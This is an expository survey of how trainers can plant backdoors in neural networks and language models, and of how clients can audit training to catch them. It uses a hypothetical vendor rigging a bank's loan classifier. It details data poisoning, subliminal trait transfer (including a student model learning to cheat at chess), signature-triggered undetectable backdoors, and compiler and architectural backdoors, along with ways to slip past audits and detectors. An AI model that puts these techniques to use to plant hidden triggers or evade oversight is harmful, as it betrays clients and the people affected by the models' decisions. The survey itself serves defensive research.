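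With this method, the auditor reproduced every weight of the image classifier ResNet-50 (23 million weights), trained from scratch, and of a fine-tuned GPT-2 model with 117 million weights. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as normal, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. Each step adds about 96 megabytes of logs, so the 100 passes through ResNet-50's training data would produce around 7.5 terabytes.

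Exact repetition also makes disputes easy to settle. The trainer and the auditor compare hashes of their checkpoints by binary search, so ten comparisons are enough to find the first difference among 1,000 checkpoints. A judge then has to repeat only the steps just before that difference. However, the auditor first has to repeat the entire run, using a random seed supplied by the trainer. An auditor who already has a fairly drawn seed can use that instead.

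*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) accepts small differences instead of eliminating them. It covers further training of a published model. The client publishes the starting weights, seeds, data order and settings before this training begins, so the trainer chooses none of them. Whoever trained the published model could still have planted a backdoor in it.

After training, the trainer commits to its checkpoints, and public randomness then selects which intervals of the run a committee repeats. The committee compares gradients, the corrections that training computes for each weight, rather than the weights. To decide how large a difference to accept, Su and colleagues ran the same steps on ten types of GPU and tripled the largest differences between honest runs. In an example with a million steps, a committee of five repeated 5% of the run in intervals of 2,000 steps, which added 14.3% to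 the total computation. The network had 24.9 million trainable weights, within a language model of 4 billion.

A trainer who cheats in one interval escapes this audit 95% of the time, so Su and colleagues rely on a deposit that a caught trainer loses. The deposit is about $493 in their example, but their formula requires far more if a backdoor is valuable. If Snoogle could earn $1 million from a single false interval, the deposit would have to be about $21 million.

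Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, checked training runs for networks of up to 2 billion weights, adding at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use. At every update, their program multiplies the weights by fixed random directions to produce a "sketch" and records a hash of it. A change that leaves the sketch unaltered has to touch many weights at once, which makes it easier to find by spot checks. The program also repeats a random 1% of the updates on the trainer's own machines. The fast version relies on deliberately obscured software to stop the trainer from forging the results, which is weaker protection than a cryptographic proof.

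If the trainer falsifies 300 updates, the 1% sample misses all of them about 5% of the time. It misses a single false update 99% of the time, and one may be enough. Snoogle could report the fair starting weights and then replace them with rigged ones in a false first update. The verifier can prevent this by always repeating the first updates. Snoogle would then have to switch networks later, and a large jump in the weights might reveal the switch.

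Liu and Sharma's certificate fixes the starting weights but omits evidence of their origin so that it also works for fine-tuning. They assume that a trainer cannot hide much in weights the verifier can inspect. The white-box undetectable backdoors described in 2022 contradict this assumption for random-feature networks. Since the verifier has the starting weights, it can guard against this by comparing them with the weights a fair seed produces.

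### How much a tolerance can hide

Zhao and colleagues point out that the attacks on proof-of-learning exploited its tolerance, and that prescribed seeds allow a much smaller tolerance. Measurements by Srivastava and colleagues show the size of the difference, with two networks trained on different data orders 133 units apart in weight space and two trained on different GPUs with the same order only 1.1 apart.

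Su and colleagues tested what an attacker can do within a tolerance. At each of 100 steps, their attacker added a small multiple of a second gradient, which favored a chosen wrong answer, to the honest gradient, using the largest multiple that would still pass the check. They tried this on 100 predictions that the language model got right by the narrowest margins. The attack reversed 86 of them without a check and none under the check on gradients, where the score of the wrong answer rose by only about 3 millionths on average.

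Checks that look at the overall distance between weights did much worse over long intervals. The table shows how often the same attack succeeded:

| Steps per interval | Weight distance, language model | Weight distance, image classifier | Gradient check, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| 10 | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| 100 | 13% | 100% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

A single distance can hide a change concentrated in a few weights, whereas the gradient check compares the whole range of differences, from smallest to largest.

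These results are encouraging, but small effects could build up. In the typical case, 100 steps closed about 14 millionths of the gap between the right and the wrong answer. At that rate, a million steps would close about a seventh of the gap. Nobody has tested whether the effect builds up this way, and honest training might undo part of it.

In another attack, Liu and Sharma tried to change the outputs of a finished network with 100 million weights on chosen texts without changing its sketch. The sketch detected every altered network they plotted, at a relative tolerance of one part in 100,000. Neither experiment involved a cryptographic key, which can be useful to its owner even if it has no measurable effect on ordinary inputs.

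Exact repetition leaves the trainer a different kind of freedom, because the auditor copies some of the trainer's rounding choices. Srivastava and colleagues consider the danger limited, since the auditor needed only 20 to 25 corrections per step. Over the whole ResNet-50 run, though, that comes to about 2 million choices. With 2 million free bits, the counting bound for seed grinding can't exclude even the rarest outcome, so the protection comes instead from how little each choice changes the network.

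Before copying the trainer's rounding choice, the auditor should also confirm that its own value lies near a rounding boundary. The published pseudocode omits this check. Coarser rounding could remove these choices. When Srivastava and colleagues rounded to 27 bits instead of 32, the auditor needed no corrections in either task.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of the whole run

A zero-knowledge proof can convince the verifier that every step was correct without revealing the data or the weights. The trainer commits to both, expresses each training step as a long list of equations between whole numbers, and proves that all the equations hold. Incrementally verifiable computation lets each new proof also confirm the previous one, so the final proof covers the entire run. Because the arithmetic is exact, hardware differences can't change the result.

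In 2024 Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues built such a system for deep networks. According to Srivastava and colleagues, the proof is only 1.36 megabytes, but proving a single training step on 16 images takes 22 minutes for an image classifier with 10 million weights. Training and auditing the same step by exact repetition took 6 seconds. At 22 minutes per step, 100 passes through a set of 50,000 images would take 13 years. Newer systems may be much faster. Liu and Sharma cite one from 2025 that needs less than a second per update for 10 million weights, but they still consider that too slow for practical use.

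The statement that the trainer proves must include the seed, because a backdoored cosine network would pass if the proof could start from any weights. If the seed is public, the verifier can compute the starting weights itself and check that the proof begins from them. If the seed is secret, as in the system of Shamsabadi and colleagues, the trainer must also prove that it ran the generator correctly.

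The schemes differ most in who determines the starting weights and in how likely they are to check any particular step:

| Scheme | Largest number of trained weights | Who determines the starting weights | Chance of checking a given step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 124 million | a formula, with a 32-bit number from the trainer | depends on how many segments the verifier repeats |
| Srivastava and colleagues | 117 million | the trainer | 100% |
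| Su and colleagues | about 1 billion | the client | 5% in the main example |
| Liu and Sharma | 2 billion | the trainer | 1% |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | 10 million | whoever the proven statement names | 100% |

### Proving closeness to the best solution

In 2025 Gefei Tan and colleagues proposed "optimum vicinity", a method that proves the delivered weights are close to the best possible ones without checking the training run. One of their concerns was that a trainer who picks the seed can bias a model even if they then follow the training algorithm correctly. The method applies to convex problems, where the error forms a bowl with one lowest point. Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no decisions, is an example.

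A standard inequality shows why this can work without a record of the run. Let F(w) be the error on the training data plus a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² on large weights, and let w\* be the lowest point. If the error itself is convex, then

‖w − w\*‖ ≤ ‖∇F(w)‖ / λ,

where ∇F(w) is the gradient at the delivered weights. The penalty makes the bowl curve upward everywhere, so a nearly flat spot must be near the bottom. With λ = 0.01 and a gradient of length 0.00001, the delivered weights are within 0.001 of the best ones. Computing this gradient takes one pass through the data, however many steps the training took.

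For such models, the seed for the trained weights hardly matters. Training leads to the same point from every start and with every data order, so the trainer gains nothing by trying many seeds. In a cosine network, this applies to the output weights if the trainer fits them by a convex method. With 1,200 features, each between −1 and 1, an error of Euclidean length 0.001 in the output weights can change a score by at most 0.001 × √1200, or about 0.035.

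The seed for the cosine features matters as much as before, because the best output weights depend on those features. If Snoogle draws the features to fit its key, the best weights for them contain the backdoor, and a proof that the output weights are close to the best ones still passes. To prevent Snoogle from favoring features that fit its key, the bank can combine the two checks by recomputing the features from a fair seed and then verifying that the output weights are close to the best ones for those features.

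The method does not extend to ordinary deep networks, whose error has many minima. Reordering the units of a hidden layer produces many equally good solutions, and solutions that do equally well on the training data may behave differently on other inputs. A proof that a network lies near one of these solutions would not show how the trainer chose it. Even in the convex case, the best solution depends on the training data, so a trainer who can alter the data can still change the solution.

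## Corruption through the training data and its order

If Snoogle also collects the loan records, it can build a backdoor into them, and training will carry that backdoor into the classifier even if Snoogle proves that it started from a fair seed and followed the agreed steps. The hash that Snoogle publishes before the draw fixes which records it uses, but does not show that they are sound.

### Poisoned examples

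Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the model learns something the client does not want. The attacker needs control of a few examples, but not of the seed, the code or the weights. For language models, the attacker can be someone other than the trainer, because much of the training text comes from public web pages that outsiders can edit.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how few poisoned documents are enough to plant a backdoor. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text and ran each configuration with three seeds. The documents trained a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise.

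The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an attacker editing Wikipedia could control about 0.27% of one common training set, over 1,600 times that share.

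The same pattern held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger was present. The attack's success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly changed when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

Nobody rigged the starting weights in any of these runs. A fair seed doesn't help because training on each poisoned document strengthens the link between trigger and response, and gradient descent can learn that link from any ordinary starting weights. A fair data order doesn't help either, since the poisoned documents were already in random positions. In further tests, packing many poisoned examples into the same batch made the attack less efficient.

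Gibberish is a crude goal, however, and more complex behavior may need more examples. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors survive the safety training that usually follows. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor, one that made a model switch from English to German.

### Finding the poison

Goldwasser and colleagues expected poisoning to be easier to detect than rigged randomness. They pointed to a 2018 method by Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Madry, which runs the training examples through the trained model, records the network's internal activations and finds the direction in which they vary most. Poisoned examples often stand out along that direction. A rigged cosine network has no poisoned examples to find, because its training data are clean and the only trace of the rigging is in weights that pass every efficient test.

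This is an expectation based on experiments, not a theorem, and the search can be very large. If an ordinary document has about 1,000 tokens, the 13-billion-weight model was trained on about 260 million documents, of which about one in a million was poisoned. An auditor who reads 10,000 documents at random has about a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

If the client supplies the data, or has checked all of it, Snoogle can poison the model only by secretly using other examples. A hash of the agreed data rules this out if the verifier checks every training step. But Choi and colleagues consider it nearly certain that an efficient verifier, which checks less than this, will miss a change to only a few data points. They say their method cannot yet detect backdoors inserted this way.

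For example, an auditor who repeats a random 1% of all updates has about an 8% chance of missing all 250 extra documents if Snoogle spreads them over 250 updates, and about a 90% chance if Snoogle puts them in only ten. However, Souly and colleagues' results suggest that Snoogle would need more documents if it used only ten updates.

If Snoogle chooses the training data, the hash only preserves evidence of any poisoning. An auditor who discovers a trigger years later can search the committed data for it, and Snoogle cannot substitute a clean dataset.

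### The order of clean data

A trainer can also damage a model without altering any example. Each training step starts from the weights that the previous steps produced, so the order of the examples affects the final weights. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues stopped models from learning by changing only the order of the data. A single badly ordered pass through the data could undo earlier progress.

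Researchers also planted backdoors by selecting clean examples whose combined update to the model's weights resembled the update that poisoned examples would produce. An attacker who cannot see the weights can rank the examples with a substitute model.

These attacks require control of the code that picks the next batch. An attacker can rearrange whole batches, move examples between batches, or use some examples repeatedly and leave others out. The attacker can do none of these if the seed determines a complete shuffle for every pass and the verifier checks that the trainer followed it. The agreed seed therefore has to determine the data order as well as the starting weights.

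More recent results show a smaller effect when the attacker controls only a little of the order. In *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) chose which 100 of 60,000 handwritten digits came first in training, to push a layer's ReLU units toward inactivity. After five passes, accuracy was 95.04%, compared with 95.93% for normal training. Part of this difference may be chance, because each figure comes from one run and choosing 20 examples did more lasting damage than choosing 50.

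Fixing the data before anyone knows the seed also makes it harder to design examples that push the weights in a particular direction, because the trainer does not know what the weights will be. Choi and colleagues noted in 2023 that examples with the same effect on almost any network might be an exception, though nobody then knew how to make them.

Li and colleagues have since come closer. They used a deliberately damaged network to design 200 images, then added them to the training data of a separately initialized network. Although the data were shuffled, accuracy fell from about 96% to between 86% and 88% in most cases. A client would notice such a loss, and the images did not steer the network toward chosen weights. Adding 2,000 images that covered all ten digits had almost no lasting effect. Still, the experiment shows that data designed with one network's weights can harm another network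 even when its initialization and data order are chosen fairly.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one language model passes a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to it. They told a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student, a second copy of the same base model, on those numbers, and it came to prefer owls too.

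Their theorem explains why this can happen when teacher and student start from the same weights, θ₀. Suppose the teacher takes one small training step, Δ, which reduces its error on some task. The student then takes one small step to imitate the teacher's output on an input x. Let J be the table of how much each output for x changes with each weight at θ₀. The teacher's output has changed by about JΔ, and for squared error, the student's step toward it is ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The inner product of the two steps is

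⟨ηJᵀJΔ, Δ⟩ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

To a first approximation, the student therefore never moves away from the teacher's direction and usually moves partly along it. Its error on the teacher's task falls or stays the same, even if x is unrelated to that task.

For example, suppose a model has two weights and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The teacher and student both start at (1, 1), and training moves the teacher to (1.1, 1). For the input (1, 2), the teacher now gives 3.1 and the student gives 3. Training the student to match the teacher on this input raises both of its weights, including the one that the teacher's training raised. A student that started at (2, 1) would give 4, so the same training would lower both weights, moving the first in the opposite direction from the teacher's change.

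The theorem covers only one small training step. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the effect lasts through a full training run. They gave a digit classifier three extra outputs with no assigned meaning and trained the teacher on digits using only its ten ordinary outputs. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned to match only the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise.

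Without ever seeing a digit, the students classified 55% of digits correctly on average over 100 seeds, compared with about 10% for guessing. The student's steps pointed only very slightly toward better digit recognition, but they did so 78% of the time. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each step that pointed in that direction, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student matched the extra outputs as well as before.

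In a similar experiment in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that students reached 75.16% accuracy with the teacher's starting weights and 9.52% with others. They also repeated the language-model experiment with a 7-billion-weight model and a teacher biased toward cats. The student named cats as its favorite animal in 91.1% of answers, up from 3.1%. With training on numbers from an unbiased teacher, the figure was 2.9%.

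The transmitted trait can be more harmful than a fondness for cats. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. The sequences contained neither names nor French, so searching them for the trigger would not have revealed it. In another experiment, a student trained on number sequences from a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9%.

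### How much depends on a shared start

Later work shows that a shared start strengthens the effect but is not strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied the starting weights and the data order of small language models separately. They then fine-tuned students on number sequences from teachers with a favorite animal. The table covers models with 160 million weights. It counts students who gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did, and shows how much that probability typically rose among them:

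| Teacher's and student's base models | Students above all controls | Median rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same start, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different start, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different start and data order | 19% | 0.8 |

Initialization mattered less in a second family of models, with about a billion weights. The median rise was 2.1 points for models with the same initialization but different training text, and 3.4 points for models with different initializations but the same text.

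Tang and colleagues had to retrain two models for this comparison because they found that the published PolyPythias models labeled as having different weight seeds did not use different seeds. Recomputing the starting weights from the stated seeds would have exposed the mistake.

Number sequences can also affect a model from another family. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Llama model trained on a million sequences from a Qwen model biased toward cats named cats in a few percent of its answers, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training. A Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests that the numbers carry the trait mainly through internal features specific to one model. Andrew Draganov and colleagues showed in 2026 that traits can also pass between families through ordinary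 prose. Shah and colleagues found in the same year that prose transfers traits to a different model more readily than numbers do.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a small add-on (LoRA). It also usually weakened when the instructions at the start of the conversation differed from those in training. Tang and colleagues later produced the effect while training all the weights of a small model, so it does not require LoRA.

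### What a late seed would block

To use the strong form of subliminal learning on a model trained from scratch, a trainer needs a teacher that starts from the same weights as the model. If Snoogle has to publish the hash of its data before the seed exists, it cannot know those weights when it writes the data. It could prepare a teacher and a dataset for a guessed seed, but a fair 256-bit draw would practically never match the guess. Choi and colleagues' formula, which computes the seed from the data, creates a similar obstacle, because tailoring the data to particular starting weights changes the seed and therefore the weights.

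Drawing the seed after the data is fixed should therefore block this route. This is an inference from the theorem and from the comparisons of shared and different initializations, since none of these experiments used that order. It also does not cover the weaker transfer between models with different initializations, or traits that pass through ordinary prose.

Some recipes train the student on a teacher's probabilities for each next token rather than on finished text, which leaves a further gap in the defense. When Tang and colleagues did this, preferences passed between models with different starting weights, and students that shared the teacher's base model did not consistently pick up more of them. Snoogle would therefore have to commit to the teacher as well, and someone would have to vouch for that teacher.

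A late seed offers no protection against subliminal learning when Snoogle fine-tunes a model from public pretrained weights. Snoogle can download the same weights, turn them into a teacher and write the data long before the seed is drawn. The seed controls only the data order, the dropout and any newly added weights. Nief and colleagues found that the strength of the effect depended much more on the seed used to generate the teacher's data than on the training seed. Snoogle could probably generate several datasets, test each on a copy of the model and commit to the most effective one.

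For such models, the client needs to know where the data came from. The commitment can include the model, instructions and seed used to generate any synthetic data, so that an auditor can regenerate it. Using a generator from a different model family should weaken the transfer through numbers, but not necessarily through prose.

Scrambling the data is less dependable. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal. But Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only their frequencies, and their smaller models still acquired 40% to 92% of the original effect.

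An auditor may also be able to infer the trait from the data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that approximately reconstructs the teacher's hidden instructions from its number sequences. It worked even on datasets that hardly changed the student's behavior, so an auditor could use it on committed data before training begins. However, those teachers were following written instructions, and a teacher with a trained-in backdoor has no such instructions to recover.

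## Corruption through architecture, code and edited weights

Even with a fair seed and clean data, Snoogle can corrupt the classifier by editing the weights after training, designing a network with a built-in backdoor, or tampering with the software that turns the network into a running program. A complete check of the agreed training run exposes edited weights because they don't match the run's result, but it will pass a backdoored design if that design was part of the agreed run.

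### A hidden check for a signature

The black-box undetectable backdoor from 2022 works on any finished model. Goldwasser and colleagues split each input into a message w, a single bit y and a string σ. The altered model first checks whether σ is a valid digital signature of w and y. If so, it gives the answer that y encodes, and otherwise it answers as the original model h would:

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if the signature is valid, and h(w, y, σ) if not.

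The model contains only a public key, which can verify signatures but not produce them. Snoogle keeps the secret signing key. To turn a refusal into an approval, it sets y to 0, signs the file and writes the signature into unimportant digits.

The input must be long enough to hold the signature. A common type of signature has 512 bits. A color picture of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values, so the signature fits into the last bits of 512 of them and changes about 256 values by one level each. The five fields of the bank's loan file are probably too short, so Snoogle would need longer files, such as files with a scanned document.

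According to the theorem, if secure signature schemes exist, every training procedure has a black-box undetectable backdoor of this kind. The clean and backdoored models differ only on inputs with a valid signature, and a tester who found such an input without the secret key would have forged a signature. Even a tester who reads the whole model and sees the check cannot find an input that passes it. The backdoor is also "non-replicable": because each signature fits only its own file, someone who has seen many altered files still cannot alter a new one. A cosine key, by contrast, works on every file once anyone learns it.

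The only assumption is that one-way functions exist, because they are enough to build signatures. In Leslie Lamport's 1979 scheme, the signer picks two random strings, a₀ and a₁, and publishes f(a₀) and f(a₁), where f is a one-way function. To sign the bit 1, the signer reveals a₁, and anyone can apply f to it and compare the result with the published value. To forge a signature on 0, an attacker would have to find a string that f maps to f(a₀). Longer messages need one pair per bit. Each pair is safe for only one signature, but John Rompel proved in 1990 that any one-way function also yields a scheme for signing many messages.

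This assumption is weaker than the ones behind the cosine and ReLU backdoors. A client can hardly rely on its failure for protection, because the protocols for drawing a fair seed use secure generators and commitments, which also require one-way functions.

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, implemented the idea for image classifiers. Their program reads a message and a signature from preset pixels and changes the network's scores if the signature is valid. The check runs separately from the network, so a client who receives the code can see it. Goldwasser and colleagues describe signature checks that fit into four network layers and look more like ordinary trained layers, but they do not prove that an inspector would miss these checks. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, consider the check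 easy to find by inspecting the weights.

### Edits that survive inspection

Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can understand it, which makes it an obvious way to hide the check. One precise version is indistinguishability obfuscation, which cryptographers can achieve in theory under plausible assumptions. It guarantees that if two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart. Goldwasser and colleagues thought this guarantee too weak to hide a backdoor, since a backdoored model gives different outputs than a clean one on some inputs.

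Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, found a way around the problem for clients who expect an obfuscated network anyway. A company might obfuscate all its networks to protect trade secrets or private training data. The proof has three steps:

1. The model stores a 256-bit string r. The backdoor runs only if the input contains a 128-bit seed that a pseudorandom generator expands into r. Snoogle picks the seed first and computes r from it.
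2. Suppose r were truly random instead. The generator can produce at most 2^128 of the 2^256 possible strings, so almost certainly no seed would give r. The backdoor could never run, and the model would have the same outputs as a clean one. Once obfuscated, the two would be indistinguishable.
3. No efficient algorithm can tell a truly random r from the generator's output. Snoogle's model is therefore indistinguishable from the model in step 2, and so from a clean one.

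This works for any network, regardless of how Snoogle trained it. For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues also assume a way to hide bits in ordinary text, because an attacker cannot change a word by a tiny amount. In their example, a typo stands for 1 and the correct spelling for 0, so a 128-bit seed would need at least 128 words. They call their constructions purely theoretical, and Choudhary and colleagues consider this kind of obfuscation impractical. A client can also refuse obfuscated networks.

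In May 2026 Choudhary and colleagues presented a method for backdooring pretrained image classifiers that needs no obfuscation. It adds a sparse pattern to the weights of the last layers and covers it with random noise. Distinguishing the backdoored classifier from one with only the noise added is at least as hard as sparse PCA, the problem that the ReLU backdoor also relies on. The proof also assumes that the original classifier makes nearly all its predictions by a clear margin, so that the noise alone does not change them.

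On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer at least 93% of the time. On two other datasets, the average success rate ranged from 61% to 96%, depending on the network. Three published detectors had a mean advantage of 0.12, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The backdoor lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 9.1 percentage points, and a client who knows what accuracy to expect would notice the larger losses.

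Eggen and colleagues object that the proof compares the backdoored classifier with a noisy one that no ordinary training run would produce. Their own method amplifies a direction the network has already learned for telling two classes apart, so they don't have to add a foreign pattern. It worked on two common types of image network, but they only conjecture that it is undetectable.

### Matching the delivered model to the run

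A fair seed does not prevent any of these edits, because Snoogle can train correctly from the agreed seed and change the weights afterwards. The client can rule this out by checking the whole run and comparing a hash of its final weights with a hash of the delivered file. If Snoogle has changed a single bit, the hashes differ. The client does not have to recognize a backdoor, so the check works however hard sparse PCA is. The noise that hides Choudhary and colleagues' pattern from an inspector would also change the hash.

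The audit has to cover every training step, because Snoogle could add a signature check in the middle of the run instead of at the end. Further training would leave the signature check intact, and an audit that repeats only a small part of the run would probably miss the edit.

It also has to cover whatever happens between training and use. Companies often round weights to fewer bits to make a model cheaper to run, and researchers have built models whose backdoors work only after this rounding. The agreement should therefore specify the rounding so that the client can repeat it and hash the result. A client who only sends queries to a model on Snoogle's servers has no file to hash, so they would need a proof that each answer came from the certified weights.

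### Backdoors in the network's design

*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) describes a backdoor hidden in a network's architecture, which specifies its layers, their connections and their activation functions. An added connection carries the original image past most of the network to a late layer, and a fixed formula on this connection detects a small black-and-white checkerboard. The formula adds almost nothing to the layer for ordinary images, but when the checkerboard is present it adds numbers large enough to outweigh the layer's normal signal.

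In the best of 50 training runs on CIFAR-10, the network correctly classified 80.2% of ordinary images and 10.0% of images with a checkerboard covering nine pixels in a corner. Random guessing among the ten classes would also be right 10% of the time.

Like the earlier architectural backdoor, this one survives retraining from scratch. After a model was trained from fresh random weights on photographs of faces, the checkerboard still reduced its accuracy to chance. A fair seed cannot prevent this, because the formula works with any weights.

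This version only makes the network fail, since its designers could not know which answer a given disturbance would produce after retraining. Snoogle could choose the answer by building the signature check into the architecture, where it would override the output whatever the weights are. The backdoor would then be part of the agreed design, although the same backdoor counts as tampering if Snoogle adds it after training.

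### Backdoors from the compiler

Before a client can run a network efficiently, a compiler must translate it into instructions for a particular chip. *ImpNet* (2022) describes a malicious compiler that inserts a backdoor during this step. The trigger worked every time, with no loss of accuracy, even though the weights and architecture were clean. In a compiled language model, the backdoor added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line function. Someone who knows the exact attack can find the backdoor in the compiled program, but otherwise detection is "intractable in general".

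An unmodified compiler can also activate a backdoor. Compilers reorder arithmetic to save time, which changes the rounding and shifts a network's outputs by a millionth or less. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) built networks that amplify these differences when a trigger is present. Before compilation, the trigger had no effect and four detectors found no backdoor. After compilation with standard compilers, the trigger worked 100% of the time, and the answers to ordinary inputs stayed the same.

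Chen and colleagues also examined the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face and found that compilation alone changed how 31 of them classified certain inputs. Nobody had planted these weaknesses, which occur where a model's two highest scores are almost equal, so a tiny difference can change which one is higher.

The bank should therefore obtain the certified weights and compile them itself. Using two independent compilers and referring any disagreement to a person would stop a backdoor that only one compiler inserts, but not a network whose trigger works with both. Chen and colleagues' attack did carry over between compilers.

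### Computing power and expertise

A proof of training is enough if the bank has specified the architecture, the code and the data, and Snoogle contributes only computing power. If the bank also buys Snoogle's expertise, Snoogle writes the recipe. It can then put a backdoor in the recipe, commit to the recipe before the seed exists, train exactly as promised and pass every check, and the certified model will contain the backdoor.

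Goldwasser and colleagues call this case "considerably harder to handle". Even their definition of an undetectable backdoor relies on an honest training procedure, Train, but in this case Snoogle writes Train.

Testing the model cannot rule out a backdoor triggered by a valid signature, since no efficient tester can find an input that passes the signature check without the secret key. The bank therefore needs someone who can read the recipe and judge what each part is for. Making Snoogle commit to the recipe before it sees the random numbers stops it from fitting the recipe to them, but this helps little against an architectural backdoor, which does not depend on those numbers.

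### Who can vouch for the recipe

The bank could insist on a standard recipe that many others already use, so that Snoogle can't add a layer of its own. Bober-Irizar and colleagues note that many slightly different definitions of even well-known networks circulate online, so the contract should name one exact file by its hash. If Snoogle may still choose the settings, it can try many combinations in private and propose one that tends to produce a weakness it wants. The bank also gives up some of the expertise it wanted to buy if it insists on a standard recipe.

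Public code review would let outsiders look for backdoors, but backdoors are easy to miss. In a user study reported in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), developers identified suspicious components as backdoors in only 37% of cases. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar study of models that process both images and text. In that study, 14 practitioners received a clean and a backdoored file for each of two models and were asked which version they preferred.

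None of the 14 participants raised a security concern in the first 15 minutes. Eight preferred the backdoored file for one model, and ten did for the other. After being told that there might be a backdoor and given five more minutes, one participant found one of the two backdoors, and several others marked harmless code as suspicious. The added code made up only 1% to 1.5% of each file. The group was small, ten of its members were doctoral students, and a paid auditor would take longer than 20 minutes. But the participants had only four files to read, whereas a real reviewer would first have to find the right file among thousands.

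If reviewers worked independently and each had a 37% chance of success, five of them would find a backdoor 90% of the time. But the backdoor that all 14 missed suggests that reviewers tend to overlook the same things. Software could help by listing every path from the input that bypasses most of the network, since Bober-Irizar and colleagues' design needs such a path. Many honest networks have such paths too, so someone still has to judge each one. According to *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, no mainstream benchmark marks the malicious parts of backdoored architectures, so it is hard to measure how well such tools work.

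Briglia and colleagues also tried monitoring the model in use. Their detector learns how a model's internal activity normally changes from layer to layer and flags inputs that depart from this pattern. In one task it caught all 500 triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 2.6% of clean ones. In another it caught 92.4% and wrongly flagged 9.9%. Snoogle could test its backdoor against the same detector before delivering the model.

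Alternatively, the bank could let someone other than the trainer choose the architecture. Five independent experts could each commit to a design, and a fair draw could then pick one. If one expert works for Snoogle, the chance of a compromised design is 20%. The bank could instead buy classifiers from two unrelated companies and grant a loan only if both classifiers approve it, so an attacker would need a backdoor in each. This roughly doubles the cost and leads to more refusals. If the bank could correct the model's answers without trusting the model, it wouldn't matter who designed it, but the known methods work only for tasks with a simple mathematical structure.

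All these measures become less certain when AI systems write much of the training code. People may accept code that nobody has fully read, as they already accept some automatically designed architectures, which Bober-Irizar and colleagues describe as hard for humans to inspect. Independence is also harder to establish, because if five experts, or two companies and an auditor, all rely on the same AI model, a flaw in that model can affect every design and every review.

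Such a flaw could also pass from one generation to the next. In 1984 Ken Thompson described a compiler that inserts a backdoor into a login program. When it compiles a new version of itself, it also inserts the code that adds the backdoor, even though the source code of both programs looks clean. An AI system that writes the training code for its successor might pass on a flaw that no person intended, though this flaw would be in code that people could read.

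AI systems could also make review more thorough, because they can read every file. They might also make it unnecessary to accept Snoogle's code. Snoogle would describe its design in a few pages of text and formulas, and the bank would have a different AI system write the program from that description. A hidden signature check would then have to appear in the description, where a reader is more likely to question it. The description must be complete enough to work from, and this approach doesn't protect against a poor choice of data or objective that looks reasonable in the description.

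### Routes and remedies

| Route | What the trainer controls | Does a fair seed help? | What else the client needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigged random layer that stays untrained | the random numbers | yes | an exact comparison of the layer with the seed's output |
| Rigged starting weights in a fully trained network | the random numbers | yes | proof that the run began from the seed |
| Trying many seeds | the number of draws | only if the trainer cannot redraw freely | a log of every draw and run |
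| Scaling, pruning or code fitted to the random numbers | choices made after the draw | only if the trainer commits first | a public commitment before the draw |
| Harmful order of clean data | the choice of each batch | yes, if it sets the order | proof that the run followed that order |
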